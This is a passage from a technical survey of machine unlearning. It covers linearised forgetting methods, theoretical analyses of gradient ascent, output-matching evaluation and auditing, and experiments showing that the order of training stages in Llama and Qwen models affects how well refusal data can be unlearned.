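f(x; w₀ + u) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · u

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. With squared error and more weights than data, gradient descent on this linear model ends at the weights nearest to w₀ that fit the data exactly. This determines the result of retraining even along flat directions.

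The earlier two-weight example shows how. Training from (0, 0) on the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), both with target 2, gave the weights (2, 0). To delete the second point:

1. Take the part of the deleted input that is at right angles to the retained input. This is (0.5, −0.5), and moving along it does not change the output on the retained point.
2. Calculate what a retrained model would output on the deleted input. The answer is 1, compared with the current 2.
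3. Move along the direction from the first step until the output has fallen to 1. This subtracts (1, −1) and gives (1, 1), the retrained weights.

A Newton step could not produce this move. But real fine-tuning did not follow the linear approximation exactly, so Golatkar and colleagues added a geometric correction and noise.

They tested the method on 500 images in five classes and deleted 25 of them. The resulting network was closer to the retrained one than a network treated with noise alone, both in its error rates and in how quickly it relearned the deleted images. The experiments were small because the method needs a matrix with one row and one column for every combination of image and class, so doubling the number of images quadruples the size of the matrix. This experiment needed 2,500 rows and 6.25 million entries, while the full CIFAR-10 training set would need 500,000 rows and 250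 billion entries, about a terabyte of memory.

### Training the linear approximation itself

In 2021, Golatkar and colleagues stopped using the linear model to predict what an ordinary network would do. They trained the linear model and used it in place of the network. Their method, Mixed-Linear Forgetting, divides the training data into core data, which nobody will ever ask to delete, and user data:

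1. Train a network in the usual way on the core data. This gives the core weights c, which then stay fixed.
2. Add a second set of weights u, the user weights. The model's output is now f(x; c) + ∇f(x; c) · u.
3. Train u on the user data, minimising half the average squared error plus a penalty of ½μ‖u‖².
4. To delete user data, replace u with u − H_R⁻¹g_R, where g_R is the gradient of the retain-set loss and H_R is its Hessian.

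The output is linear in u, though still highly non-linear in the image. The loss is therefore quadratic and strongly convex, and the last step gives exactly the user weights that retraining would produce.

The model from the first section, which outputs w² and learns from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, has a W-shaped loss landscape. Linearising it around a core weight of 1 gives the output 1 + 2u and turns the two valleys into a single bowl, with its minimum at u = 1.5, where the output is 4. After the 10 is deleted, the slope at 1.5 is 8 and the curvature is 8, so a Newton step moves u to 0.5. The output is then 2, the mean of the remaining numbers. The model has to stay linearised, because putting the trained weight 1 + 1.5 into the original network would give 6.25 instead of 4.

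Instead of inverting H_R, Golatkar and colleagues find the removal step v by minimising

½ · vᵀH_R v − g_Rᵀv

with stochastic gradient descent. This is another quadratic loss, and its only minimum is H_R⁻¹g_R. They add noise to hide the remaining error. Two or three passes through the data were enough, compared with 50 for retraining.

They tested the method on a ResNet-50 with several sets of photographs, deleting 10% of the images in ten equal requests. The result was indistinguishable from a retrained linearised network on error rates, relearning speed and a simple membership attack, which guesses whether an image was in the training data. The method also worked for deleting a whole class, the kind of deletion for which influence functions are least accurate.

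#### What linearisation costs

Golatkar and colleagues describe their linearised network as comparable in accuracy to ordinary fine-tuning. In *LQF*, Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020) measured the difference for a closely related method. Across a range of image-classification tasks, the median error was 12% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, so an error rate of 10% would become 11.2%. The increase was 47% for an earlier way of linearising networks and 71% for a linear classifier on frozen features. LQF corrects for differences in curvature between directions, which noticeably improved its results. Mixed-Linear Forgetting trains without this correction, so it may lose more accuracy.

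The comparison is more favourable than a developer should expect, for two reasons. For the two most specialised datasets, on aircraft models and bird species, the core data included 30% of the task's own training images, which the developer could never delete. The removal tests used a penalty 50 to 100 times as strong as the one in the accuracy comparison. A strong penalty makes removal easier, but Golatkar and colleagues note that it reduces accuracy.

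They also prove a bound on the information about deleted data that remains in the weights:

I ≤ [γ^τ · c₀ · (c₁r²/s² + d) + c₂/(Bs²)] / (1 − (1 + a) · γ^τ)

Here τ is the number of steps used to compute the removal, r is the share of data deleted per request, s is the noise level, d is the number of weights and B is the batch size. γ is 1 − μ²/β², where β is the largest curvature, and the other letters are constants. More steps shrink the first term, but only more noise or larger batches shrink the second.

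The bound is weak in practice because γ is very close to 1. With μ = 0.0005 and β = 1, γ^τ is still above 0.999 after the roughly 2,300 steps in three passes through CIFAR-10. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

The most restrictive condition is that core data can never be deleted. Golatkar and colleagues suggest using large generic collections such as ImageNet as core data. If someone asked to remove a core image, the developer would have to correct c, which is an ordinary non-convex problem. Changing c would also change ∇f, and therefore the loss that determines the user weights u. To delete all the user data at once, the developer only has to set u to zero.

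### Linearised transformers

*Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (Liu, Golatkar and Soatto, 2023) extended the approach to ViT-L/16, a large image transformer pretrained on ImageNet. It introduced a way to compute the linearised output in a single pass through the network, with up to twice the usual computation.

Linearity also allows a simpler way to delete data. If several linearised models share the same pretrained weights, averaging their user weights has the same effect as averaging their outputs. A developer can therefore split the data into shards, train one set of user weights on each and publish only the average. To delete a point, the developer removes its shard's weights from the average and can then retrain on the rest of that shard. Users run a single model, whereas SISA requires them to run many.

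The table gives accuracy in per cent when only the last attention block is trained. The datasets are listed from closest to ImageNet to furthest.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linearised | Linearised, 50 shards | Linear classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 95.8 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 88.8 | 89.0 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
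| FGVC-Aircrafts | 69.9 | 62.2 | 47.7 | 58.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 67.3 | 67.2 | 41.5 | 57.4 |
| Average of all seven datasets | 85.0 | 84.3 | 75.7 | 81.6 |

On average, linearisation lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. It performs best on tasks so close to ImageNet that a linear classifier on frozen features does almost as well. Linearisation is least necessary for these tasks, because training that classifier is already a convex problem. On aircraft, where the pretrained features are a poor fit, the linearised model closes only about a third of the gap between the classifier and ordinary fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues trained the last seven blocks, ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.7% on aircraft, while the linearised model reached 60.5%.

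Sharding lowers accuracy more than linearisation does, and the developer accepts this loss before anyone asks for a deletion. Removing data after that has little further effect. Dropping 25 of the 50 shards lowered accuracy by only another 4.0 points.

These results support the view that non-linearity in the weights is a large part of the problem, since removal works in networks of realistic size once that non-linearity is gone. However, the network can no longer learn new features from the user data, because the core weights fix the features in advance.

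### Gradient ascent in a two-layer network

Gradient ascent on the forget set's loss is one of the simplest unlearning methods. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) analyse a single step of it in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. Their networks have n hidden units and fixed outgoing weights, and are trained without a regularisation penalty to separate two classes.

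Under the logistic loss, the weights of such a network keep growing once it classifies every training point correctly, but their direction settles. Earlier work proved that the direction approaches a stationary point of a different problem, which is to find the smallest weights that classify every point with a margin of at least 1. At a stationary point of that problem, the weights are a sum of separate contributions from the training points:

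w = Σ λᵢ · yᵢ · ∇N(xᵢ; w)

Here N is the network's output, yᵢ is +1 or −1, and λᵢ is a non-negative number. A gradient ascent step on a deleted point moves the weights along that point's term, so a step of the right size removes the term completely.

The remaining sum is a good solution for the retain set only if the points hardly overlap. For example, a linear model might be trained on the retained inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the deleted input (0.6, 0, 0.8), all labelled +1. The smallest weights with a margin of 1 are (1, 1, 0.5), and the deleted point contributes 0.625 times its input. Subtracting this contribution leaves (0.625, 1, 0), whereas retraining would give (1, 1, 0). The error affects only the first retained point, which overlaps with the deleted one. If the deleted input were (0, 0, 1), subtraction would give the same weights as retraining.

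The theorem for networks therefore has strict conditions. For m training points:

- The squared length of every input is between 0.9 and 1.1.
- The inner product of any two inputs is at most e/(4mn), where e is no more than 0.01.
- The trained network is already close to a stationary point of the margin problem.

After one ascent step of the right size, the weights have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − 82e/m with an approximate stationary point for the retain set. Changing the weights can switch ReLU units on or off, so the proof uses a slightly corrected network in which every unit stays on or off as before. Melamed and colleagues extend the result to groups of points and prove that the unlearned network still classifies new data well when the data form two clusters of a particular kind.

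Real datasets are far from meeting the second condition, that inputs be nearly orthogonal. With 1,000 points and 100 hidden units, the inner products between inputs must be below 0.000000025. Random inputs would need about 1.6 quadrillion dimensions to meet that limit, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions and resembles other images of its class.

The conclusion is also weaker than for linear models. In a linear model, the margin problem has one solution, and the unlearned weights must point in almost the same direction as the retrained ones. A network's margin problem can have many stationary points, and the theorem does not show that the ascent step ends near the one retraining reaches. Melamed and colleagues therefore call their criterion a necessary condition for unlearning.

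Overlap between the forget set and the retain set causes problems in convex models too. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that in logistic regression, combining gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can end further from the retrained model than the original model was. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that in linear regression, the damage from gradient ascent concentrates on the retained points most aligned with the deleted one.

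### Coherence and leaving the old minimum

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) study the same combination of ascent and descent near the minimum where training ended. They count unlearning as successful if the weights leave that minimum rather than return to it.

The answer depends on coherence, which measures how far the curvature of different points' losses lies in the same directions. Ordinary training on 50 points, with batches of five and η = 0.3, shows why it matters:

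- **High coherence.** Every point's loss has curvature 2 in the same direction. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by about 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, so the weights return.
- **Low coherence.** Each point's loss curves in a direction of its own, with curvature 100. The average curvature in each direction is still 2. But a given point is in only a tenth of the batches, and the curvature in its direction is then 100/5 = 20. That step multiplies the distance by 1 − 0.3 × 20 = −5, and the other steps leave it unchanged. The average squared distance grows by a factor of 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 = 3.4 per step, so the weights leave.

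Chang and Khanna calculate coherence from a table with an entry for every pair of points. If each point's loss curves in only one direction, the entry for points i and j is √(hᵢhⱼ) times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between their directions, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the curvatures of their losses. Coherence σ is the table's largest eigenvalue divided by the largest curvature of any single point. It is 50 in the first case and 1 in the second.

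For unlearning, they blend the curvature of each retained point with that of each forget-set point and compute σ for the blends. Let λ be the largest curvature of the average blend, n_R and n_F the sizes of the two sets, B the batch size and α the weight on ascent. The weights leave the minimum if

λ ≥ √2 · σ / (η · [(1 − α) · n_F · √(n_R/B − 1) + α · n_R · √(n_F/B − 1)])

With 50 points in each set, B = 5, α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.094σ, so doubling the coherence σ doubles the curvature at which the weights start to leave. A second theorem gives a curvature below which the weights return in at least some landscapes. In simulations with artificial Hessians, the two limits closely followed the actual boundary.

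#### Why memorised examples are easier to dislodge

Chang and Khanna conclude that networks forget memorised, noisy examples more easily. They analyse a two-layer convolutional network whose inputs contain a signal shared by the whole class and random noise unique to each example. If the signal is weak, the network fits the noise. Random noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so coherence is low and the weights leave the minimum more easily.

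The proof gives only limited support for this. It divides an upper bound on the table's largest eigenvalue by an upper bound on the largest curvature, and the ratio of two upper bounds is not a bound on coherence. Even that ratio changes by at most a factor of two between very noisy and very clean data.

The experiments provide more direct evidence. Chang and Khanna added noise to CIFAR-10 images, trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted them perfectly, and then tried to unlearn 10% of the images (the forget set). The table gives the average loss on the forget set, with standard deviations.

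| Unlearning steps | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.3 | Noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.18 ± 0.21 | 0.17 ± 0.15 | 1.14 ± 0.61 |
| 350 | 0.65 ± 0.77 | 0.85 ± 0.80 | 2.45 ± 1.51 |
| 450 | 2.50 ± 2.35 | 2.93 ± 1.29 | 5.58 ± 1.84 |

The loss rises fastest with the most noise, but the two lower noise levels hardly differ. By step 450, all three averages exceed 2.3, the loss a network gets by giving each of the ten classes equal probability. A retrained network would probably do better than that on a random tenth of the images, so these networks have lost more than retraining would remove.

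Leaving the old minimum is therefore a different goal from matching a retrained model. Memorised points are easy to remove in Chang and Khanna's sense, but removing them should change a model's predictions more than removing other points would.

### When retraining learns a new feature

The favourable results above depend on fixed features or on points that hardly overlap. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) built a small network in which deletion changes the features. The label can be predicted from its inputs in two ways. A shortcut works for all the data, while the product of two inputs gives the correct label in the retain set and the opposite label in the forget set. The forget set can be an arbitrarily small share of the data, but its values are scaled up so that the opposing effects of the two sets cancel out.

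Training on all the data therefore teaches the network only the shortcut. Retraining on the retain set teaches it the product, and the shortcut's share becomes negligible as training continues. Unlearning would have to create a feature the original network never had.

Dolgova and colleagues prove that two common methods have difficulty with this. One trains on the forget set with random labels. When 1% of the data is deleted, this method leaves the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the product, even if it also trains on the retain set. The other, gradient ascent, eventually reaches the right balance between the two features, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

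A constructed example can prove that a problem is possible but not that it is common. Dolgova and colleagues also deleted 20% of CIFAR-100 from the training data of a small image transformer and compared eight unlearning methods. Using a flower-photograph task that the network had not trained on, they measured how many of the retrained network's features were missing after unlearning, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features. The classifier reached 90.3% accuracy with the retrained network's features and 89.7% with the original network's. With the unlearned networks' features, accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%.

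The original network was also missing fewer of the retrained network's features than any of the unlearned networks were. In this transformer, deleting the data had hardly changed the features that mattered for flowers, and most of the loss came from unlearning methods damaging features that retraining would have kept.

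## Tests of unlearning methods on convolutional networks and transformers

Most of the unlearning methods that are practical for large networks have no certificate. They briefly fine-tune the trained network, usually raising its loss on the forget set while keeping its loss on the retain set low. Georgiev and colleagues argue that these methods lack a way to tell when to stop, which strong convexity would provide.

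### Missing targets

With a strongly convex loss, descent on the retain set leads to the retrained model, and the size of the remaining gradient limits the distance to that model. In a network that already fits the retain set, the gradient is close to zero before unlearning begins, so further descent hardly changes the outputs on the forget set. Many methods therefore use gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set. But ascent can raise that loss without limit, whereas the goal is to match the loss that a retrained network would have.

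That target differs between examples, such as the circles and the cat labelled "chair" from the first section. Suppose the original network gives both a circle's label and the "chair" label a probability of 99%, which is a loss of 0.01. A retrained network might give the circle's label 98% and the "chair" label 1%, for losses of 0.02 and 4.6. If ascent raises both losses to 2.3, the average of the two targets, each label ends up with a probability of 10%, so ascent has stopped too early for the cat and much too late for the circle.

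Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem and credit Jamie Hayes and others with identifying it. They followed individual CIFAR-10 images as they ran SCRUB, a popular method that combines ascent and descent. Different images came closest to their targets at different times, and many then moved past them. Retained images can also have the wrong targets. Retraining may raise the loss on a retained image that resembles the deleted ones, but these methods are designed to keep that loss low.

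### Comparing outputs with retrained networks

To measure how close a method gets, Georgiev and colleagues compare distributions of outputs. Their score, KLoM, works as follows:

1. Train 100 networks on the retain set.
2. Train another 100 networks on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each.
3. For one image, record every network's margin, a measure of how strongly it favours the correct class.
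4. Sort the margins into bins and add up p · ln(p/q) over the bins, where p is the share of retrained networks in a bin and q is the share of unlearned networks.

The score is zero if the two histograms are identical. An empty bin counts as a share of 0.00001, which limits the score to about 12. If the retrained networks split evenly between two bins and all the unlearned networks fall into one of them, the score is 5.1. Georgiev and colleagues calculate the score for images in the forget set, images in the retain set and new images, and report the 95th percentile for each group.

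An older test, U-LiRA, measures how well an attacker can distinguish unlearned images from images the network never saw. A network that guesses at random passes this test because its guesses don't depend on which kind of image it is given. In one experiment, gradient ascent achieved a nearly perfect U-LiRA score by lowering accuracy on new images by 20%. Such a network would score poorly on KLoM because retrained networks do not behave that way.

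KLoM still measures only outputs, one image at a time, so it cannot detect information that remains in the weights. It also reveals little about examples like the circles, whose outputs hardly change under retraining. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines the related question of whether an evaluator can miss a deletion even when the unlearning is exact.

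### What happens when the targets are known

Georgiev and colleagues first tested how well fine-tuning works if the developer already has the outputs of a retrained network. Their procedure, oracle matching, minimises the squared difference between the fine-tuned network's outputs and the retrained network's outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. They tried it on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on Living-17, a 17-class subset of ImageNet.

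Oracle matching came close to the retrained networks' output distributions with less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. A network trained from scratch needed more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. A sample of about 4% of the training data was enough to represent the retain set. Most examples that reached their targets stayed there as fine-tuning continued.

Although the networks' losses were still non-convex, a short descent from the old weights brought their outputs close to those of networks retrained without the forget set. For these forget sets, the earlier methods' lack of information about which outputs to aim for was therefore a bigger obstacle to matching outputs than separate minima were.

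In the earlier two-weight example, descent on the retained point leaves the weights at (2, 0), although a retrained model would output 1 on the deleted input. Adding that output as a target gives the loss

½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + ½(w₁ − 1)²

which has a single minimum at (1, 1), the retrained weights. The target removes the flat direction.

Oracle matching can be faster than ordinary descent even when the loss is strongly convex. Georgiev and colleagues fitted a ridge regression with 400 weights to 100 random points and deleted five of them. Less than 0.01% of the required change in the weights, by squared length, lay in directions that the retained inputs span. In the other directions, only the penalty moves the weights during ordinary descent, so each step shrinks the error only slightly, multiplying it by 1 − 2ηλ. Oracle matching was much faster because the deleted inputs add curvature in those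 directions. With a penalty 100 times as strong, ordinary descent was slightly faster than oracle matching.

Combining gradient ascent and descent at first moved the model's weights quickly towards the retrained weights, but they then diverged. In this convex problem, a developer could limit the divergence by monitoring the slope of the retain-set loss. Georgiev and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for a neural network.

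### Predicting the targets

Oracle matching needs the retrained network that unlearning is supposed to replace. Datamodel matching uses predicted outputs instead:

predicted output for x = current output for x − Σ βᵢ(x)

The sum covers the forget set, and βᵢ(x) estimates how much training on image i raises the output for x. To compute these estimates, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 networks on random halves of the data and fitted a linear regression for each image and class. They then fine-tuned the original network towards the predicted outputs.

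The tests used nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from Living-17. Some were random, while others contained related images, such as dogs facing the same way. Measured by KLoM, datamodel matching approached the quality of full retraining with much less fine-tuning compute, and it did better than gradient ascent, gradient descent on the retain set, and SCRUB. These older methods often scored worse overall than leaving the network unchanged.

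Datamodel matching did not reproduce the retrained networks exactly. Its largest errors were on some retained images, perhaps because fine-tuning reversed part of the original overfitting. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on new images was 89.5% to 89.9%, about a percentage point higher than the retrained networks' 88.3% to 88.5%. SCRUB's accuracy fell to about 82% for two forget sets, and gradient ascent's fell to 11% for one.

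The memorisation score from the first section measures only an image's effect on the network's output for that same image. Using this score alone worked as well as using the full set of estimates for random forget sets, but not for sets of related images, because training on one related image also supports the network's predictions for the others.

The reported compute leaves out the 20,000 training runs because a developer can reuse the estimates for later requests. If training on half the data takes half the compute, these runs use as much as 10,000 full retrainings. Even if each deletion then used 95% less compute than retraining, the method would reduce total compute only after about 10,500 separate requests. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 networks were enough for effective unlearning, which would lower the number of requests to about 530. But they also expect that the estimates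 may need recalibrating after many deletions. The developer would also have to keep these estimates, which come from networks trained on the data to be deleted.

TRAK, a predictor based on influence functions, took about a thousandth of the compute of the full regression. Its results were worse, but still better than those of the earlier fine-tuning methods. None of these experiments involved a language model. Predicting a separate output for every possible token would take far more compute than predicting one for each of 10 or 17 classes.

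#### Work since 2024

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues examined gradient ascent using the same score and the same way of choosing forget sets. They found the missing targets problem even with a forget set of ten random images. They argue that statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets may be a central cause of gradient ascent's failures.

Better predictions should improve datamodel matching, and Ilyas and Engstrom name near-perfect unlearning as a possible use of MAGIC. However, MAGIC may not work over long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that MAGIC's calculation overflowed when applied to the whole training run of a model with 86 million weights. After a modification to prevent the overflow, the correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the results of actual retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22. For stretches of 100 steps from saved checkpoints of a 152-million-weight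 model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. Developers could therefore predict targets more easily for data from a short, late stage of training than for data used throughout.

### Turning guesses into a lower bound on ε

KLoM does not estimate ε. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, by Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar, Anastasia Koloskova and Sanmi Koyejo, describes a test that gives a lower limit on it:

1. Set aside some training data as candidates for deletion and divide them into m batches.
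2. Choose half of the batches at random, train a network on them together with the retain set, and then unlearn them.
3. Give an auditor the network's outputs, its initial weights and the order of the data. The auditor guesses which batches were in the training data and may skip some of them.
4. Repeat with new random choices and count the correct guesses.

To prepare, the auditor runs training and unlearning many times, knowing which batches are included each time. These runs show what outputs to expect for each example when its batch is included and when the batch is left out.

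If unlearning is perfect, the final network contains no information about the choice, and about half of the guesses will be right. A certificate limits how much better the auditor can do. With δ = 0, every choice must lead to almost the same distribution as retraining, within a factor of e^ε. The distributions for two different choices can therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). If there are M equally likely choices, the auditor can identify the correct one with a probability of at most

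e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

There are 20 ways to choose three of six batches, so a random guess is right 5% of the time. At ε = 1, an auditor can pick the right three at most 28% of the time. An auditor who exceeds 28% over enough runs shows that ε is greater than 1. When only some of the guesses are right, the calculation also counts how many choices would match the guesses equally well. The result is a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

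#### Methods without a valid certificate

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and an LSTM, an older type of language model, trained on Shakespeare's plays. They did not test transformers. For CIFAR-100, they chose the deletion candidates either at random or from classes mostly different from those in the retain set. The table gives the lower bounds on ε.

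| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, different classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Alternating descent and ascent | 96–101 | 0–66 | 0.2–14.4 |
| Newton step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

On CIFAR-100, most of the bounds are above 50 or 60, far too high for a useful guarantee. The Shakespeare results look better partly because the test was less sensitive. With 400 batches, 100 guesses and ten runs, even perfect guessing would have given a bound of only about 34.

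A bound of 142.5 on ε corresponds to about 71% correct guesses on 3,000 images per run, with another 1,500 skipped, so it does not mean that the auditor could identify every deleted image. The bound is large because ε applies to the whole forget set of 2,250 images, and small leaks from many images add up.

The audit tested the damped Newton step of Zhang and colleagues and found a lower bound on ε of 142.5. It attributes this high bound to a certificate that requires a convex loss, but their theorem also covers non-convex losses if the damping and noise are large enough. The audit added only as much noise as their CIFAR-10 experiment, where the settings implied an ε of at least 99,000, so its bound does not contradict the certificate. The result shows that this version of the method leaks information, but not that non-convexity is the reason.

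More noise lowered the bound at the expense of accuracy:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Lower bound on ε | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 19% |

#### Certified methods, and the meaning of a bound near zero

The audit also covered *Rewind-to-Delete* and a clipping method developed by Koloskova, Koyejo and colleagues. The bounds were small for *Rewind-to-Delete* and close to zero for clipping.

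A lower bound of zero is consistent with any value of ε, so it cannot confirm a certificate. For the clipping method, the bound stayed at about zero for certificates ranging from ε = 1, a strong guarantee, to ε = 100,000, a practically meaningless one.

The clipping audit used only six large batches, because guesses about single images are hardly better than chance when a method adds this much noise. If the auditor had guessed all six batches correctly in each of 100 runs, the bound would have been only about 3.2. The audit of the uncertified methods on CIFAR-100 used 4,500 single images, and perfect guessing would have given a bound of more than 1,000. These different limits partly explain the gap between the two groups.

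A better attack might also find information that this auditor missed, especially if it used the weights as well as the outputs. The network in the *Rewind-to-Delete* audit had also learned little, so it contained little information for an attack to find. Its accuracy was about 4% on 100 classes because it trained for only 40 steps to meet the theorem's conditions and limit the noise.

The test also assumes δ = 0, whereas certificates based on Gaussian noise need a positive δ. Allowing a small positive δ would probably not change the conclusion about the uncertified methods, because a δ of 0.00001 could explain an auditor's success in only one run out of 100,000, and the auditor succeeded far more often than that.

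#### A check on convex losses

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited two certified methods on convex problems to find out how much of the gap was due to the test. The methods were the Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues, applied to a loss with one weight, and output perturbation, applied to a linear regression. Here the auditor worked directly with the weights and made 200,000 guesses.

| Certified ε | Lower bound, Newton step | Lower bound, output perturbation |
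|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10.2 |

The highest bound this test could report was about 10.2, so the true value in the last cell may be higher. These lower bounds are much closer to their certified values than the clipping method's were on a network. But for logistic regression, the lower bound was zero. The unlearned and retrained weights were only about 0.00003 times as far apart as the certificate allows for, so the noise hid the difference. A wide gap between the certified value and the audit's lower bound can therefore arise even when the loss is convex, because the proof covers a much worse case than the one the auditor tests.

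### Models trained in stages

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then examples of safe behaviour. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, asked whether the order of the stages affects unlearning. They studied "local" methods, which use only gradients on the forget set and don't depend on how the model was trained.

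#### The theorem

The theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than data points. Training starts from zero weights and has two stages, one on dataset A and one on dataset B. Each stage minimises the squared error on its dataset plus a penalty on the squared distance from the previous stage's weights. One model trains on A first, and the other on B first. After both stages, the two models take the same gradient ascent steps on a forget set of k points.

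Let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, and let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs in the forget set. Because both models have the same labels, the labels cancel out when we subtract one model's update from the other's. After t steps, the difference is

Δₜ = (I + (2η/k) · XᵀX)ᵗ · Δ₀

Any part of Δ₀ that lies in the directions of the forget set's inputs grows exponentially, while the rest stays the same. Yu and colleagues prove that with randomly drawn data, the growing part is almost never zero. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the models' predictions on m test points is at least

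s² · p² · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ / (4m)

Here p is the initial length of the growing part, the positive number s measures how strongly that part affects the test predictions, and ρ is a positive growth rate. Once the two models' predictions are far enough apart, they cannot both be close to those of the same retrained model.

In the two-weight example, let A be the input (1, 1) and B the input (1, 0), both with target 2. Suppose the weights start at (0, 0) and each training stage moves them to the nearest weights that fit its point exactly. Training on B and then A gives (2, 0). Training on A first gives (1, 1), and training on B then moves the weights to (2, 1). Retraining on B alone to delete A would give (2, 0).

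Gradient ascent on A matches retraining for only one of the two training orders. The model trained on B first already has the retrained weights, and its error on A is zero, so ascent doesn't change them. The other model outputs 3 on A's input, an error of 1, and each step of ascent with η = 0.05 multiplies this error by 1.2. After ten steps, it outputs about 8.2, whereas the retrained model outputs 2.

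Every training loss in this theorem is convex. The difficulty comes from the order of the training stages and from data that don't determine a single solution, so it does not require separate valleys or negative curvature. The proof covers only gradient ascent on a squared error, although Yu and colleagues expect other local methods to have the same problem. They exclude methods that use the retain set, certified methods with stronger access to the data or model, and training designed to make later deletion easier. For instance, gradient descent on the retain set with a fixed penalty on the size of the weights would bring both models in the example to the same minimum.

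The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the predictions separate in practice. This matters because gradient ascent eventually ruins a model anyway, and developers try to stop before then.

#### Llama and Qwen models

To see whether the order matters over a short period of unlearning, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion weights. All of them trained on the same four datasets:

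- 4,000 general instructions with answers
- 4,000 questions about the invented authors in TOFU
- 8,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, with worked solutions
- 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests

The other three datasets always came in this order, but the refusals came first, second, third or last. The developers then had to unlearn the refusals. Without the refusals, the same three stages remain in the same order, so all four versions of a model have the same retraining procedure as their target.

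Yu and colleagues ran one epoch of unlearning on the refusals, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO). The table shows the results of gradient ascent for three models. The forgetting score is the fall in the average log-probability of 21 ways of refusing. The maths column gives the change in GSM8K accuracy in percentage points.

| Position of refusals | Llama 8B: forgetting | Llama 8B: maths | Llama 13B: forgetting | Llama 13B: maths | Qwen 14B: forgetting | Qwen 14B: maths |
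|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | −5.2 | 0.5 | +12.1 | 0.1 | +5.9 |
| Second | 7.2 | −9.1 | 0.3 | +19.3 | 1.4 | −7.5 |
| Third | 8.2 | −14.3 | 0.6 | +18.7 | 2.7 | −22.5 |
| Last | 2.9 | −2.2 | 0.1 | +36.2 | −0.9 | +0.7 |

For Llama 8B, the forgetting score was about five times as high when the model learned the refusals first as when it learned them last. The change in maths accuracy differed by 24 points between training orders for Llama 13B and by 28 points for Qwen 14B. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was weakest when the model had learned the refusals last. For Qwen 14B, gradient ascent even made refusals more likely when they were learned last.

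The starting point explains only part of this. Some versions of the two smaller Llama models gave nearly the same predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps. The divergence persisted when Yu and colleagues changed the learning rate.

Randomness between runs may account for some of the differences. Because of the cost, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds only for the smallest Qwen model. The variation between seeds was small at first but grew steadily during unlearning. Yu and colleagues also did not train a model without the refusals, so they could measure how far the four versions were from one another but not how far each was from its target.

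#### Forgetting a phrase or its meaning

The order of training also affected what unlearning removed from a model. Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights to give three kinds of answer to 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded offers to help. They tried all six orders of training on these answers, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two offers.

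In four of the orders, only the deleted wording became less likely, and the model still favoured the other offer. In the other two, the only ones in which the model had learned the deleted wording first, both offers became less likely than the refusal. Testing only for the deleted wording would not have revealed this difference.

Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026) reported that changing the questions and using strategic prompts could still extract information that standard tests suggested had been removed from language models. The study does not isolate non-convexity as the cause.
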